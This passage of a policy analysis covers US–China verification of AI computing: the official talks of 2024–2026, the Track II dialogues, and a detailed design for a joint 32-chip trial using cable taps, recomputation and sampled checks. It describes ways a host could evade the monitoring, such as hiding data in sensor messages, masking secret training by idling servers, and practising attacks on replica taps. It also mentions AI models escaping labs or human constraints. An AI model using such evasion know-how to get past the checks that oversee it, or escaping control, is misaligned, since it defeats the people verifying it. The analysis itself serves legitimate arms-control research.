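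The third remedy is a separate security module that both countries build. They could design it together from scratch, which would make it harder for either to slip in a backdoor. If they could not work that closely, each could make its own processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative cost for this duplication, from 5% of the AI chip's price to 10%. Other countries could also trust the device, unless they thought Washington and Beijing were colluding.

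The part that compares the two processors' outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one country's enclosure inside the other's. They leave the technical details of linking the processors to later work, so this remedy is the least developed of the three. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, since rival states managed to trust only very simple chips.

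A module for a first trial could only count and sign the traffic on one rack's cables, with a Chinese and an American processor checking each other. Neither Nvidia nor Huawei would have to redesign a chip or share its secret keys. The module would do much the same job as a network tap, and China could probably accept it more easily than a tracking or shutdown function inside an American chip.

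## What official talks and unofficial dialogues have said about verification

Neither government has publicly proposed a shared security module or any other instrument for measuring the other's AI. Their published summaries of AI talks between May 2024 and November 2026 seem to contain nothing about verification or joint technical work. The closest official remark was US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing new models. Private experts have been more specific, and a few have explicitly called for verification.

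### The official talks

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. Accounts differ on what the meeting covered. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses of AI, whereas Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, says it covered AI's risks, global governance and other shared concerns.

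That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was not a formal agreement, and neither country's policy depended on the other's. Such a promise does not need verification, because each side intends to keep it whatever the other does. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because the evidence is inside nuclear command systems.

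Official talks on AI risks then lapsed for two years. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, notes that the Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader aim, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would "check brakes before setting off".

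Bessent also said such talks would probably not be happening if China were ahead in AI. He planned to start from American best practices and values and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Talks on those terms would be closer to the US instructing China than to the two countries running a joint experiment.

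Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session took place about four months later, in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry announced the session along with tariff cuts and plans for a trade council. Economic officials can set up a forum, but a trial inside a data centre would presumably also need the consent of each country's security agencies.

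A few days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own summary. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They agree on the substance, which is a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. But the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and wrote "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new term.

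Diplomats can accept such differences in a summary, but a trial would need a single protocol with the same meaning in both languages. The protocol for the 1988 experiment was 105 pages long.

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). China's public summary had not listed that work, so this was an American expectation rather than an agreed agenda. Comparing test methods would be useful, but it would not help either government detect a model the other had not declared.

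### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the official Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named superintelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", their new label for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention verification, joint research or military AI.

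The understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed a week later that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. China has not published its own version, so this account comes only from the US government.

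It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. The two governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, because Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

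The incident channel was also still vague. Neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. An alert is only a statement by the other side. If Beijing reported that a model had escaped from a laboratory and that engineers had since shut it down, Washington could not independently check either claim.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

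The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began Track II talks on AI and security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The participants include scientists, policy researchers and former officials. The topics have ranged from loss of control over AI systems to cyberattacks and biological weapons. R. David Edelman, an American participant, discusses his seven years in the dialogue in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026).

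In seven years, the dialogue has mostly produced documents, including reports by each side on the project and three reports on AI terminology. The terminology work is relevant to a verification trial, which would depend on agreed definitions, such as what counts as training.

After the Beijing summit, CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), five essays by Xiao, Sun and other Chinese scholars that draw on the dialogue. The essays are signed, so they represent their authors' views, not a text that Brookings or either government accepted. None proposes that one country measure computing in the other, but three suggest technical work that comes close to it.

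Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recommends joint discussions on evaluating AI models and testing their safety. In an article published just before the summit and summarised by the newsletter on Chinese AI policy, she also suggested "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. In such an exercise, officials or experts talk through an imagined crisis. They could rehearse a dispute over a suspicious instrument reading without using any instruments. Xiao considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and wants to begin with narrow issues where the two countries' interests overlap.

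Qi Haotian of Peking University wants a crisis channel to "verify" AI incidents. The two sides would use it only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, how far it has spread and whether someone has faked it. They would exchange a short list of facts, such as the time, the affected sector, the steps taken to contain the problem and how confident they were about who caused it, and leave the question of blame for later. The channel would still rely on declarations, but it would give both governments a practical reason to want evidence for them.

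Qi also suggests that some testing and validation practices might be shared in the future, to create what he calls "limited two-way transparency" between the two militaries. He hedges this heavily, with "perhaps even" and "limited and localized", but it is still a notable suggestion from a Chinese specialist writing about military AI.

The third idea comes from Dong Ting, also of CISS, who works on disinformation. She proposes that the two countries make their technical standards for labelling AI-generated content compatible, so that either could trace a video's origin and check whether anyone had altered it. This form of attestation would require engineers from both countries to agree on formats and test them together, but would not require access to data centres. Success would provide some evidence that Chinese and American engineers can build a shared checking system, though it would not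 involve the secrets that make AI verification difficult.

The dialogue has some influence on governments. It helped prepare the Geneva meeting, and it can reach Chinese officials through CISS, which does research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. CISS also works with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, on unofficial AI talks between China and the United States and between China and Europe. A proposal for a trial could therefore reach the right ministries, but none has emerged publicly from either series of talks.

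### Scientists' calls for verification

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and Western countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI systems, such as a ban on copying themselves without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They also wanted governments to require developers to register large training runs.

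In Venice that September, the group called for international funds for research on AI safety and verification, including methods that let a state check a developer's safety claims without exposing the developer's secrets. The participants hoped that states might later use the same methods to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Such declarations resemble the third claim a trial could test, that a run used the declared code, data and amount of computing. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for verifiable global red lines.

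Unlike the Tsinghua essays, these statements are agreed texts, and prominent Chinese scientists signed them. But the signatories spoke only for themselves, and calling for research is much easier than letting a foreign engineer attach a device to a cable. The statements show that leading scientists in both countries consider verification a legitimate subject for joint work, but give little indication of what either government would allow.

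The November 2026 paper by Shih, Song and colleagues is the clearest case of Chinese and Western scholars working together on this problem, but they did not test any equipment. No unofficial dialogue appears to have run a technical trial of verification, even on a single rack of chips.

### What Chinese experts might accept

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, addresses verification in one sentence of his essay, writing that problems with verification and "persistent deficits in strategic trust" in arms control make dialogue harder. He is discussing nuclear weapons and the use of AI in controlling them, an area where he thinks the two countries cannot expect much openness soon. On military matters, he favors building on existing principles and avoiding "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation".

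Sun is much more hopeful about civilian AI. He sees "considerable room" for the two countries to assess technological risks together, including loss of control over advanced systems. He does not discuss a trial on a few commercial chips running a throwaway model, but it might count as civilian under his distinction. The Chinese government could easily disagree, since it might regard any measurement of advanced chips as a matter of national security.

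Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is more concerned about who would write the rules. According to the summary of her article in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, she supports exchanges on incident reporting, model evaluation methods and red-teaming if they are reciprocal, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews or compliance systems that the United States had defined alone. This is a direct objection to Bessent's plan to spread American practices. A trial would probably fail Cai's condition if an American laboratory designed the whole test and then invited China to take part. In 1988, by contrast, the agreement allowed each side's preferred method.

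Cai also wants limits on cooperation, and warns against using AI security as a reason to treat civilian models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats. A trial that tests a narrow claim and has a fixed end date would suit her better than permanent monitoring.

The newsletter cautions that such articles are not government policy, though they help shape the debate in China. Statements from state and party outlets are more authoritative, but they have focused on the danger of AI or on American behaviour. A state-run newspaper's editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (China Daily, 2026), supported dialogue a week before the Shenzhen summit but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again four days after the editorial.

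In the same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A party journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership considered the subject foolish, so the essay is good evidence that the concern has reached official circles. That concern does not mean the government would accept foreign inspectors.

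### The range of American views

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A trial between two countries would create no global rule, so it would not conflict with what he has said. But a president who does not want limits on AI has little reason to put political effort into learning how to verify them.

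Outside the government, Americans disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. He also favours tighter export controls but would keep them out of the safety talks. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander describe both proposals and consider them too ambitious. They would postpone red lines until regular contact between experts had restored a minimum of trust.

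McGuire's constraints would need verification more than anything else on this list, because each country would give something up only if the other did too. The Center for American Progress, concerned about loss of control over AI systems, has also urged the two countries to explore ways to pace frontier development. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

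In 2025 Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, made the more practical proposal of bringing the national laboratories into unofficial talks with China. Most participants in AI dialogues study policy or build models, whereas the laboratories have experience with instruments that must be acceptable to a suspicious host country. Laboratory scientists helped negotiate the 1988 experiment and then carried it out. However, laboratory employees work on government contracts, so their presence would move a Track II meeting towards Track 1.5, and both governments would probably have to approve it. China would also need to send people with similar skills.

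### "AI safety in parallel"

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes the main alternative to a joint trial, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present. He argues that each country should instead make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and that contact between them would help both do this better. MacCarthy and Schonander have endorsed this approach.

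The two sides would share methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, and warnings about new threats. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build more capable models. Sheehan favors sharing techniques that add much more to safety than to capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even America's adversaries to use it. Where a technical exchange seemed too risky, the experts could discuss their general approach to testing.

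Sheehan expects both countries to learn something. Technical research on the safety of advanced models is more established in the United States. China has four years of experience with detailed AI rules, including compulsory registration and testing of models, and he argues that the rules did not dramatically slow its industry.

The second purpose of the contact is to let each government know roughly what the other is doing. Without any information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. Sheehan argues that the two sides can learn about each other without trust, because a long conversation often makes it obvious whether people have thought seriously about a problem. The Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they are testing for a certain risk, but they can combine their impression of those officials with an analysis of China's interests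 to predict what China might do.

This approach has considerable advantages over a trial. It can begin immediately in existing forums, and it needs no foreign equipment or access to chips. It might also survive a diplomatic crisis better, since neither country's safety work would depend on the other's cooperation. It would also reduce the risk of accidents directly, because a Chinese laboratory that adopted a better test for escape attempts by AI models would be safer even if no American ever confirmed that it had.

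The approach gives up verification. A good conversation can reveal whether the other side's experts are competent, but it is a poor way to find out whether they are telling the truth. A well-informed delegation could describe excellent tests that its country's military laboratories do not use. Before 1988, more evidence of Soviet expertise would not have settled US doubts about the size of Soviet nuclear tests.

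The choice between sharing safety methods and measuring chips depends partly on which danger is greater. Sharing methods may achieve more if the main danger is that a laboratory in either country will make a terrible mistake. But if the main danger is that both countries would like to slow down and neither will go first, only a way for each to check that the other is holding back can help. Sheehan published his essay on 23 July 2026, five days before the developers' statement drew public attention to the second problem.

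The two approaches are partly compatible. A trial requires neither trust nor a binding limit. Going by Bucknall and colleagues' assessment, verification research would probably also pass Sheehan's test, because it does little to improve anyone's models. American and Chinese engineers could start by exchanging results from tests each side had run in its own country, which would fit easily within Sheehan's framework.

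The conflict begins when engineers need access to the other country's equipment. MacCarthy and Schonander's version of the parallel approach excludes any step that one side takes only because the other does the same. A joint trial is such a step, since each host would admit visitors in return for sending its own. The exchange would be small and temporary, but it would still be a bargain. Sheehan himself objects mainly to a bargain in which China would offer more safety in return for looser chip controls. He thinks safety work done as a grudging concession would fail. That objection applies less to a trial, because even a half-hearted host would produce measurements the visitors could examine.

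Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, in which case the two countries would "need to adapt quickly". But verification is hard to speed up. American and Russian nuclear scientists took more than a decade to get from a 1996 plan to a prototype. If the two governments don't test any instruments together until they want a limit, they may have to negotiate it without knowing what they can check.

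## A design for a first joint trial

A small first trial could run a publicly downloadable model on 32 AI chips in each country for about two months. The design below is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it. It combines published methods with numbers chosen to show how the methods would work together.

### The claim and the pass mark

The two sides would test a single claim, that a cluster ran only a declared open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights. This claim rules out training and the use of any other model. Because both sides would already have the weights, the host would not give away a model, and the visitors could repeat the cluster's computations on their own machines.

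The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) similarly argues for cooperating on open models because outsiders can examine them without blind trust. It adds that the US AI Action Plan endorses open models and that China has long treated them as central to its innovation policy. But examining a published model is much easier than showing that a particular cluster runs nothing else, so the trial would still need instruments.

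A model with about 30 billion parameters would be a better start than Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese candidate that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says came very close to the best American models. The published DiFR experiments, which compared a host's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, covered models of up to about 30 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 60 gigabytes and fit in the memory of one H200, so no server needs to share work with another.

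Each site would run 60 sessions of six hours, three a day for 20 days. The host would run only declared work in 30 of them. In another 15, 5% of the work would be undeclared, and in the last 15, 0.5%. To pass, the visiting team would have to:

- detect undeclared work in all 15 of the 5% sessions
- detect it in at least 13 of the 15 sessions at 0.5%
- wrongly accuse the host in no more than one of the 30 honest sessions.

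The two sides would sign this pass mark, in English and Chinese, before anyone installed a cable. On the day of the second explosion in 1988, the White House declared CORRTEX effective. An agreed pass mark would make such a hasty verdict harder to defend.

### Equipment at the two sites

The American host would use Nvidia H200s and the Chinese host would use Huawei Ascends, in four servers of eight chips each. Each side would analyse the results on chips it trusts. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post about the tap-and-recompute scheme, argues that rivals can agree to physical inspection but probably not to rely on the same chip.

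Each server would have a single data cable, and each country would attach its own tap to it. Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers much more practical than taps on individual chips, whose connections carry far more data and are harder to modify. The two taps would hash the same traffic, and any difference between their hashes would show that at least one tap was faulty or rigged. Each country would also bring a spare set of taps for the other to keep and take apart.

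The traffic would be light. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, a server produces 16,000. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that sending answers to customers one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of overhead to each token. That comes to roughly 26 million bits a second per cable, less than the 39 million their software simulation handled.

The two sides could also cap the speed of the cables between the servers. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and an external link that is fast enough to carry text but too slow for the updates needed to train across several groups. A cap would prevent the four servers from training a model together, though one server could still train a small model alone.

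Recomputation cannot check some messages, such as reports of a chip's temperature or fan speed. The host could hide information in them, so the protocol should forbid them from leaving the cluster. During the trial, visitors would watch the cables and doors, helped by radio and sound sensors that, as Cankaya suggests, send out only an alarm.

Installation and inspection might take ten days. The teams would then spend five days on open calibration, running the same public prompts on both kinds of chip and publishing the differences. This copies the most useful preparation for the 1988 explosions, the exchange of yields and rock samples from five past tests. It would also measure how far Huawei and Nvidia chips disagree when their operators run the same model honestly, a measurement that seems to be missing from the published research.

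### Running the sessions

A small control group on the host's side would put the 60 sessions in random order and give the visitors a hash of the schedule, so the host could not change it later. Neither the visiting team nor the host's measuring team would know which sessions were honest.

The undeclared work would use either a different model, a compressed version of the declared model, or a copy of the declared model with some further training. Each of these would be used in five sessions at each share, and the host would label all of it as ordinary work. Compression is fairly easy to detect, at least between Nvidia chips, but light further training may not be.

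The host would divide its records into segments of 5,000 answer tokens, each with the prompts that produced it. A session would yield about 276,000 segments. After each session, the visitors would choose segments at random, and both teams would rerun them in a room from which only verdicts could leave. The prompts and weights are public, so the trial doesn't need this secrecy, but it would let the teams practice it.

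A segment that failed the first test would go to a second, stricter one. The teams would rerun the segment on the host's type of chip, with the same software and the same number of simultaneous requests, and look for an exact match. The Americans would probably have to use Chinese-owned Ascends, but they would not need to trust those chips as long as they kept the host's declared answer off them.

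Cankaya warns that a mismatch might come from cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray, and that a cheat can always blame a malfunction. He recommends an agreed series of steps, each requiring more disclosure and investigation than the last, that ends by assigning a cause. In a real inspection nobody could be sure that this cause was the right one, but in the trial the teams could check it against the schedule and work out how often the procedure led to a false accusation or missed cheating.

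### How many segments to check

Suppose the first test flags 95% of undeclared segments and 1% of honest ones. The 1% is the limit on false alarms in the DiFR experiments, and the 95% is an assumption that the calibration would have to confirm. If f is the undeclared share and n the number of checks, the chance of flagging at least one undeclared segment is:

1 − (1 − 0.95f)^n

If 5% of the work is undeclared, each check has a 4.75% chance of finding some of it. The chance that at least one of 100 checks finds some is 1 − 0.9525^100, or about 99%.

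When 0.5% of segments are undeclared, each check has a 0.475% chance of finding one, and 100 checks would find at least one 38% of the time. The visitors would need 1,000 checks to bring that chance back to about 99% (1 − 0.99525^1,000). If the test flagged only half of undeclared segments, they would need about 1,840 checks for the same chance.

More checks also produce more false alarms. The last column of the table assumes that the second test wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the honest segments that reach it.

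| Undeclared share | Checks per session | Chance of detection | First-test false alarms in an honest session | Chance of a false accusation in an honest session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 99% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 38% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 1% |

The second test matters most for the smaller share, 0.5% undeclared work. With 1,000 checks, the first test alone would raise about 10 flags in an honest session and 15 in a session with that share. Chance could easily explain the difference. The visitors would need roughly 6,000 checks to tell the two kinds of session apart by flag counts alone, with 95% reliability in each direction.

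Since the visitors would not know what share to expect, they would make 1,000 checks in every session. If the prompts are about as long as the answers, repeating 1,000 segments would take about 25 minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier, or 25 hours for all 60 sessions. The main expense would be staff time, including time spent investigating flags.

On these assumptions, the visitors should detect undeclared work in nearly every session that contains it. They should make about 0.3 false accusations across the 30 honest sessions, so the pass mark allows one. The weak point is the assumption that the two tests fail independently. An unrecorded software update on a server, for example, might cause honest work to fail both tests. Half the sessions are honest so that the trial can measure how often this happens.

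A 99% chance of detection may be more than an agreement needs. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied cheaters trying to stay hidden. Such a cheater is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. A 38% chance would be enough if the loss were about three times the gain. A trial can measure only the probability, so governments would have to judge the loss themselves.

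### Checking for hidden training

The sessions above test whether the host passed off another model's answers as the declared model's. They would not reveal a server that secretly trained a model and sent nothing out. Two further days, which would not count toward the pass mark, could test whether the visitors can detect such training. The host would choose when to run a small training job on one server, and the visitors would look for it with power meters, memory wipes and a record of the server's output. If a server spent 5% of its time training, it would produce about 800 fewer tokens a second. The visitors could notice the drop only if normal output varied by less than that, and the host could hide it completely by keeping its servers slightly idle from the start.

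Each side could also bring an instrument of its choice for these days, as the 1988 agreement allowed both seismology and CORRTEX. That would partly meet the Chinese objection to procedures the United States has designed alone.

### Reporting the results

The visiting team and the host's measuring team would each write down a verdict for every session and exchange hashes of their verdicts before the control group opened the schedule. The teams could then compare the instruments' results with a true answer, which the scientists of 1988 never had.

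The agreement would require the two sides to publish the schedule, both sets of verdicts and the error rates within, say, 60 days, whatever the results. That would prevent a repeat of the dispute over the unpublished 1988 yields.

Sixty sessions at each site would also be better evidence than a single explosion. A method that detected only 70% of the 0.5% sessions on average would have about a 13% chance of catching at least 13 out of 15 at one site, and under a 2% chance of doing so at both. But even if neither team made a false accusation in 60 honest sessions, the true rate of false accusations could be as high as 5%. That is acceptable for an experiment, but far too high for a treaty under which each accusation might cause a crisis.

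### What each side would learn and reveal

Both governments would learn how well the method works on the other's chips and how the other behaves as a host. The American team would also learn how fast Ascend chips run a familiar model, how much power they use and what software they need. The Chinese team would learn less about American hardware, because Chinese companies can already buy the H200 under licence. The Chinese host could reduce this imbalance by using an older Ascend chip or limiting its speed.

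The spare equipment also creates a risk. Cankaya points out that an attacker could practise in secret on a replica of the verification system. The taps that each side took home to inspect would be ideal for this. If the two sides published the designs and paid outsiders to attack them, they might find some weaknesses first, but an intelligence agency would have a strong reason to keep its best attack secret.

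For the same reason, the trial would provide little evidence about leaks. The host could plant a secret number on the cluster and ask the visitors to recover it. If they succeeded and admitted it, the design would need to change, but if they reported failure, the host would not know whether to believe them. The host would learn more by examining its own copy of everything the taps had sent.

### How published proposals compare

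The closest published work is the November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues on how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims and how the two countries could organise research that both would trust. It covers three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The trial described here is narrower because it tests one claim, mainly by measuring equipment. Shih and colleagues consider this sort of testing necessary before anyone can identify practical arrangements. They also want public authorities and companies involved, and this trial would need both.

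*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, proposes an "expert verification exchange". Both have worked on nuclear weapons, and they urge AI specialists to prepare the technical work now even if an agreement seems unlikely. They also warn that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification. A successful trial would not remove that obstacle, but it could stop opponents from arguing that nobody knows how to check.

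Cankaya's draft is more ambitious than the trial. He doubts that totals, such as the amount of computing in a training run, are enough to show whether a country is following detailed rules, and he wants a system that can identify every calculation a model performs. The trial follows his method on a very small scale. Amodo's H200 pilot has most of the same parts but only one owner, and would be a natural source of equipment for the American side.

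### A trial by institutes in a third country

Universities or research institutes could run the same 60 sessions in a neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland, with Nvidia and Huawei servers in one building. This would probably be quicker to arrange, though export rules would still apply. It would also be better for calibration, because engineers could run the same prompts on both kinds of server for months.

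The Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories could organise the trial. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends the Center for unofficial dialogues, but does not propose a trial. Sandia is a nuclear weapons laboratory, which might alarm Chinese universities.

A trial in a third country cannot test whether either government would tolerate foreign instruments in its own facilities. The private seismic stations of 1986 set a precedent because they stood on Soviet soil, whereas a trial in Singapore would be on neither government's territory. The two governments may be closer to accepting visits than they seem. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October that the governments were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, at the Trump administration's urging. If those visits take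 place, access to a rack of commercial chips should look like a modest request. Otherwise, the institutes' version is probably the best available.

### A later trial with secret weights

A more demanding trial would test whether a training run used the declared code, data and computing, without revealing the resulting model. The host could use the small run described earlier, which trains a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens using eight chips for a little over ten hours. It would save the weights at 200 evenly spaced points and give the visitors a hash of each set. To check an interval, the teams would start from the weights saved at its beginning, repeat about three minutes of training and compare the result with the weights saved at its end.

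Sampling saves much less here, because the run has only 200 intervals. If the host had falsified 10 of them (5%), the visitors would have to repeat about 50 intervals for a 95% chance of finding a false one. If it had falsified only one (0.5%), they would have to repeat 190. It would be simpler to repeat the whole run, which is possible at this size but not for a model that took months to train.

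Choosing where to repeat the work is the harder problem, because the room would hold secret weights and could no longer be a rehearsal. Lawfare describes a more encouraging pilot by the privacy group OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. It used confidential computing, in which a chip isolates a program from the machine's owner and attests to what it is running. Lawfare argues that this approach could work at scale today. That may be true for a company and a friendly government, but the United States and China would again face the question of who made the chip.

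### The gap between 32 chips and 100,000

Success on a small cluster would not prove that the method works in a large commercial data centre. A larger site would not need more checks to detect a given undeclared share, but that share would amount to much more computing power. An undeclared 0.5% is about a sixth of one chip in a 32-chip cluster, but 500 chips in a data centre with 100,000. Those 500 chips could reach the strictest proposed training limit of 10^24 operations in about two months.

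A full system would also produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of workloads a day. At the trial's assumed rate of one false accusation per 100,000 checks, a million checks a day would produce ten false accusations daily. The rate might also be higher, because operators of large data centres constantly change their software and the number of requests each chip handles.

The trial would also avoid most of the complications of a commercial site. It would have four cables to guard, whereas a commercial site with 100,000 chips would have 12,500 servers of the same kind. Large models run across many chips or servers, and some machines in a data centre do work unrelated to AI, so inspectors would need separate rules for them. At a commercial site, a leak from the sealed room could also expose customers' private prompts.

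The host's cheating would also be unrealistic, because the host would cheat on request, in ways both sides had listed, and would gain nothing by succeeding. A government that wanted to hide a training run from a rival would have months to prepare and could use methods it had never shown anyone.

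## Whether mutual distrust rules a trial out

Even a trial with 32 chips in each country would put Chinese engineers beside American servers for about two months, and American engineers beside Chinese ones. The argument that distrust makes this impossible has four steps:

1. A trial gives a rival's engineers access to the host's machines, buildings and staff.
2. The visitors can use that access to steal secrets or sabotage equipment.
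3. Neither government can work out beforehand how much it might lose.
4. So neither government will agree.

Step 1 is true of any trial on home soil, though the host decides how much access to give. The best evidence on the other steps comes from the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories, which worked together in the 1990s until accusations of spying ended the programme. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives a detailed history of the programme in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). His account is well informed but not neutral, because he is defending a programme he helped to start.

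### Visits between the weapons laboratories

The contacts began with basic physics. In July 1978, six months before the two countries established full diplomatic relations, Los Alamos hosted 12 Chinese scientists who were touring American laboratories. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk about a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people knew at the time that Yang also had close friends in China's nuclear weapons programme. He became the main go-between for the two sides.

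In 1982 Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the Lop Nur test site in north-west China. Agnew was the first Westerner to visit it. He walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples, because his old colleagues wanted to know how well the ground carried seismic signals. The Soviet Union did not hand over comparable samples until 1988.

Five Americans visited Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories in June 1990. Their hosts knew that three of them were involved in foreign intelligence analysis. According to *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, from the American diplomats' association AFSA, Yang arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities.

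China did not get equal access. In February 1994 General Qian Shaojun and the weapons scientist Hu Side toured the three American weapons laboratories. Their delegation had asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the Lop Nur visit, but the US Department of Energy refused.

At this stage, access seems to have benefited the Americans at least as much as the Chinese, but it did not reveal everything. In the first week of October 1994, Hecker and four colleagues visited China's nuclear weapons academy in Mianyang, whose scientists answered questions candidly. That same week the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur, and Hecker did not know at the time. Visitors to a laboratory do not automatically learn its most important secrets, which counts against step 2.

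### The official programme and the Beijing demonstration

The US State Department approved an official programme in July 1994 but limited it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to safeguards, the methods for keeping track of nuclear material. Hecker had wanted it to include basic science and nuclear weapons safety. Representatives of six US government bodies supervised the contacts, because many officials worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea.

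The two sides began holding workshops in 1996 and started joint projects in 1997. Their agenda included technologies for verifying agreements. The most important event was a week-long joint demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. American and Chinese specialists showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

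This may be the closest the two countries have come to a joint verification experiment, but it was easier to accept than a trial on AI chips would be. The institute was civilian, the equipment was meant to help China protect its own material, and no American was using it to check a Chinese claim.

Still, both governments agreed to this work while American officials openly feared espionage. Step 4 is therefore wrong as a general rule.

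### The Cox Report

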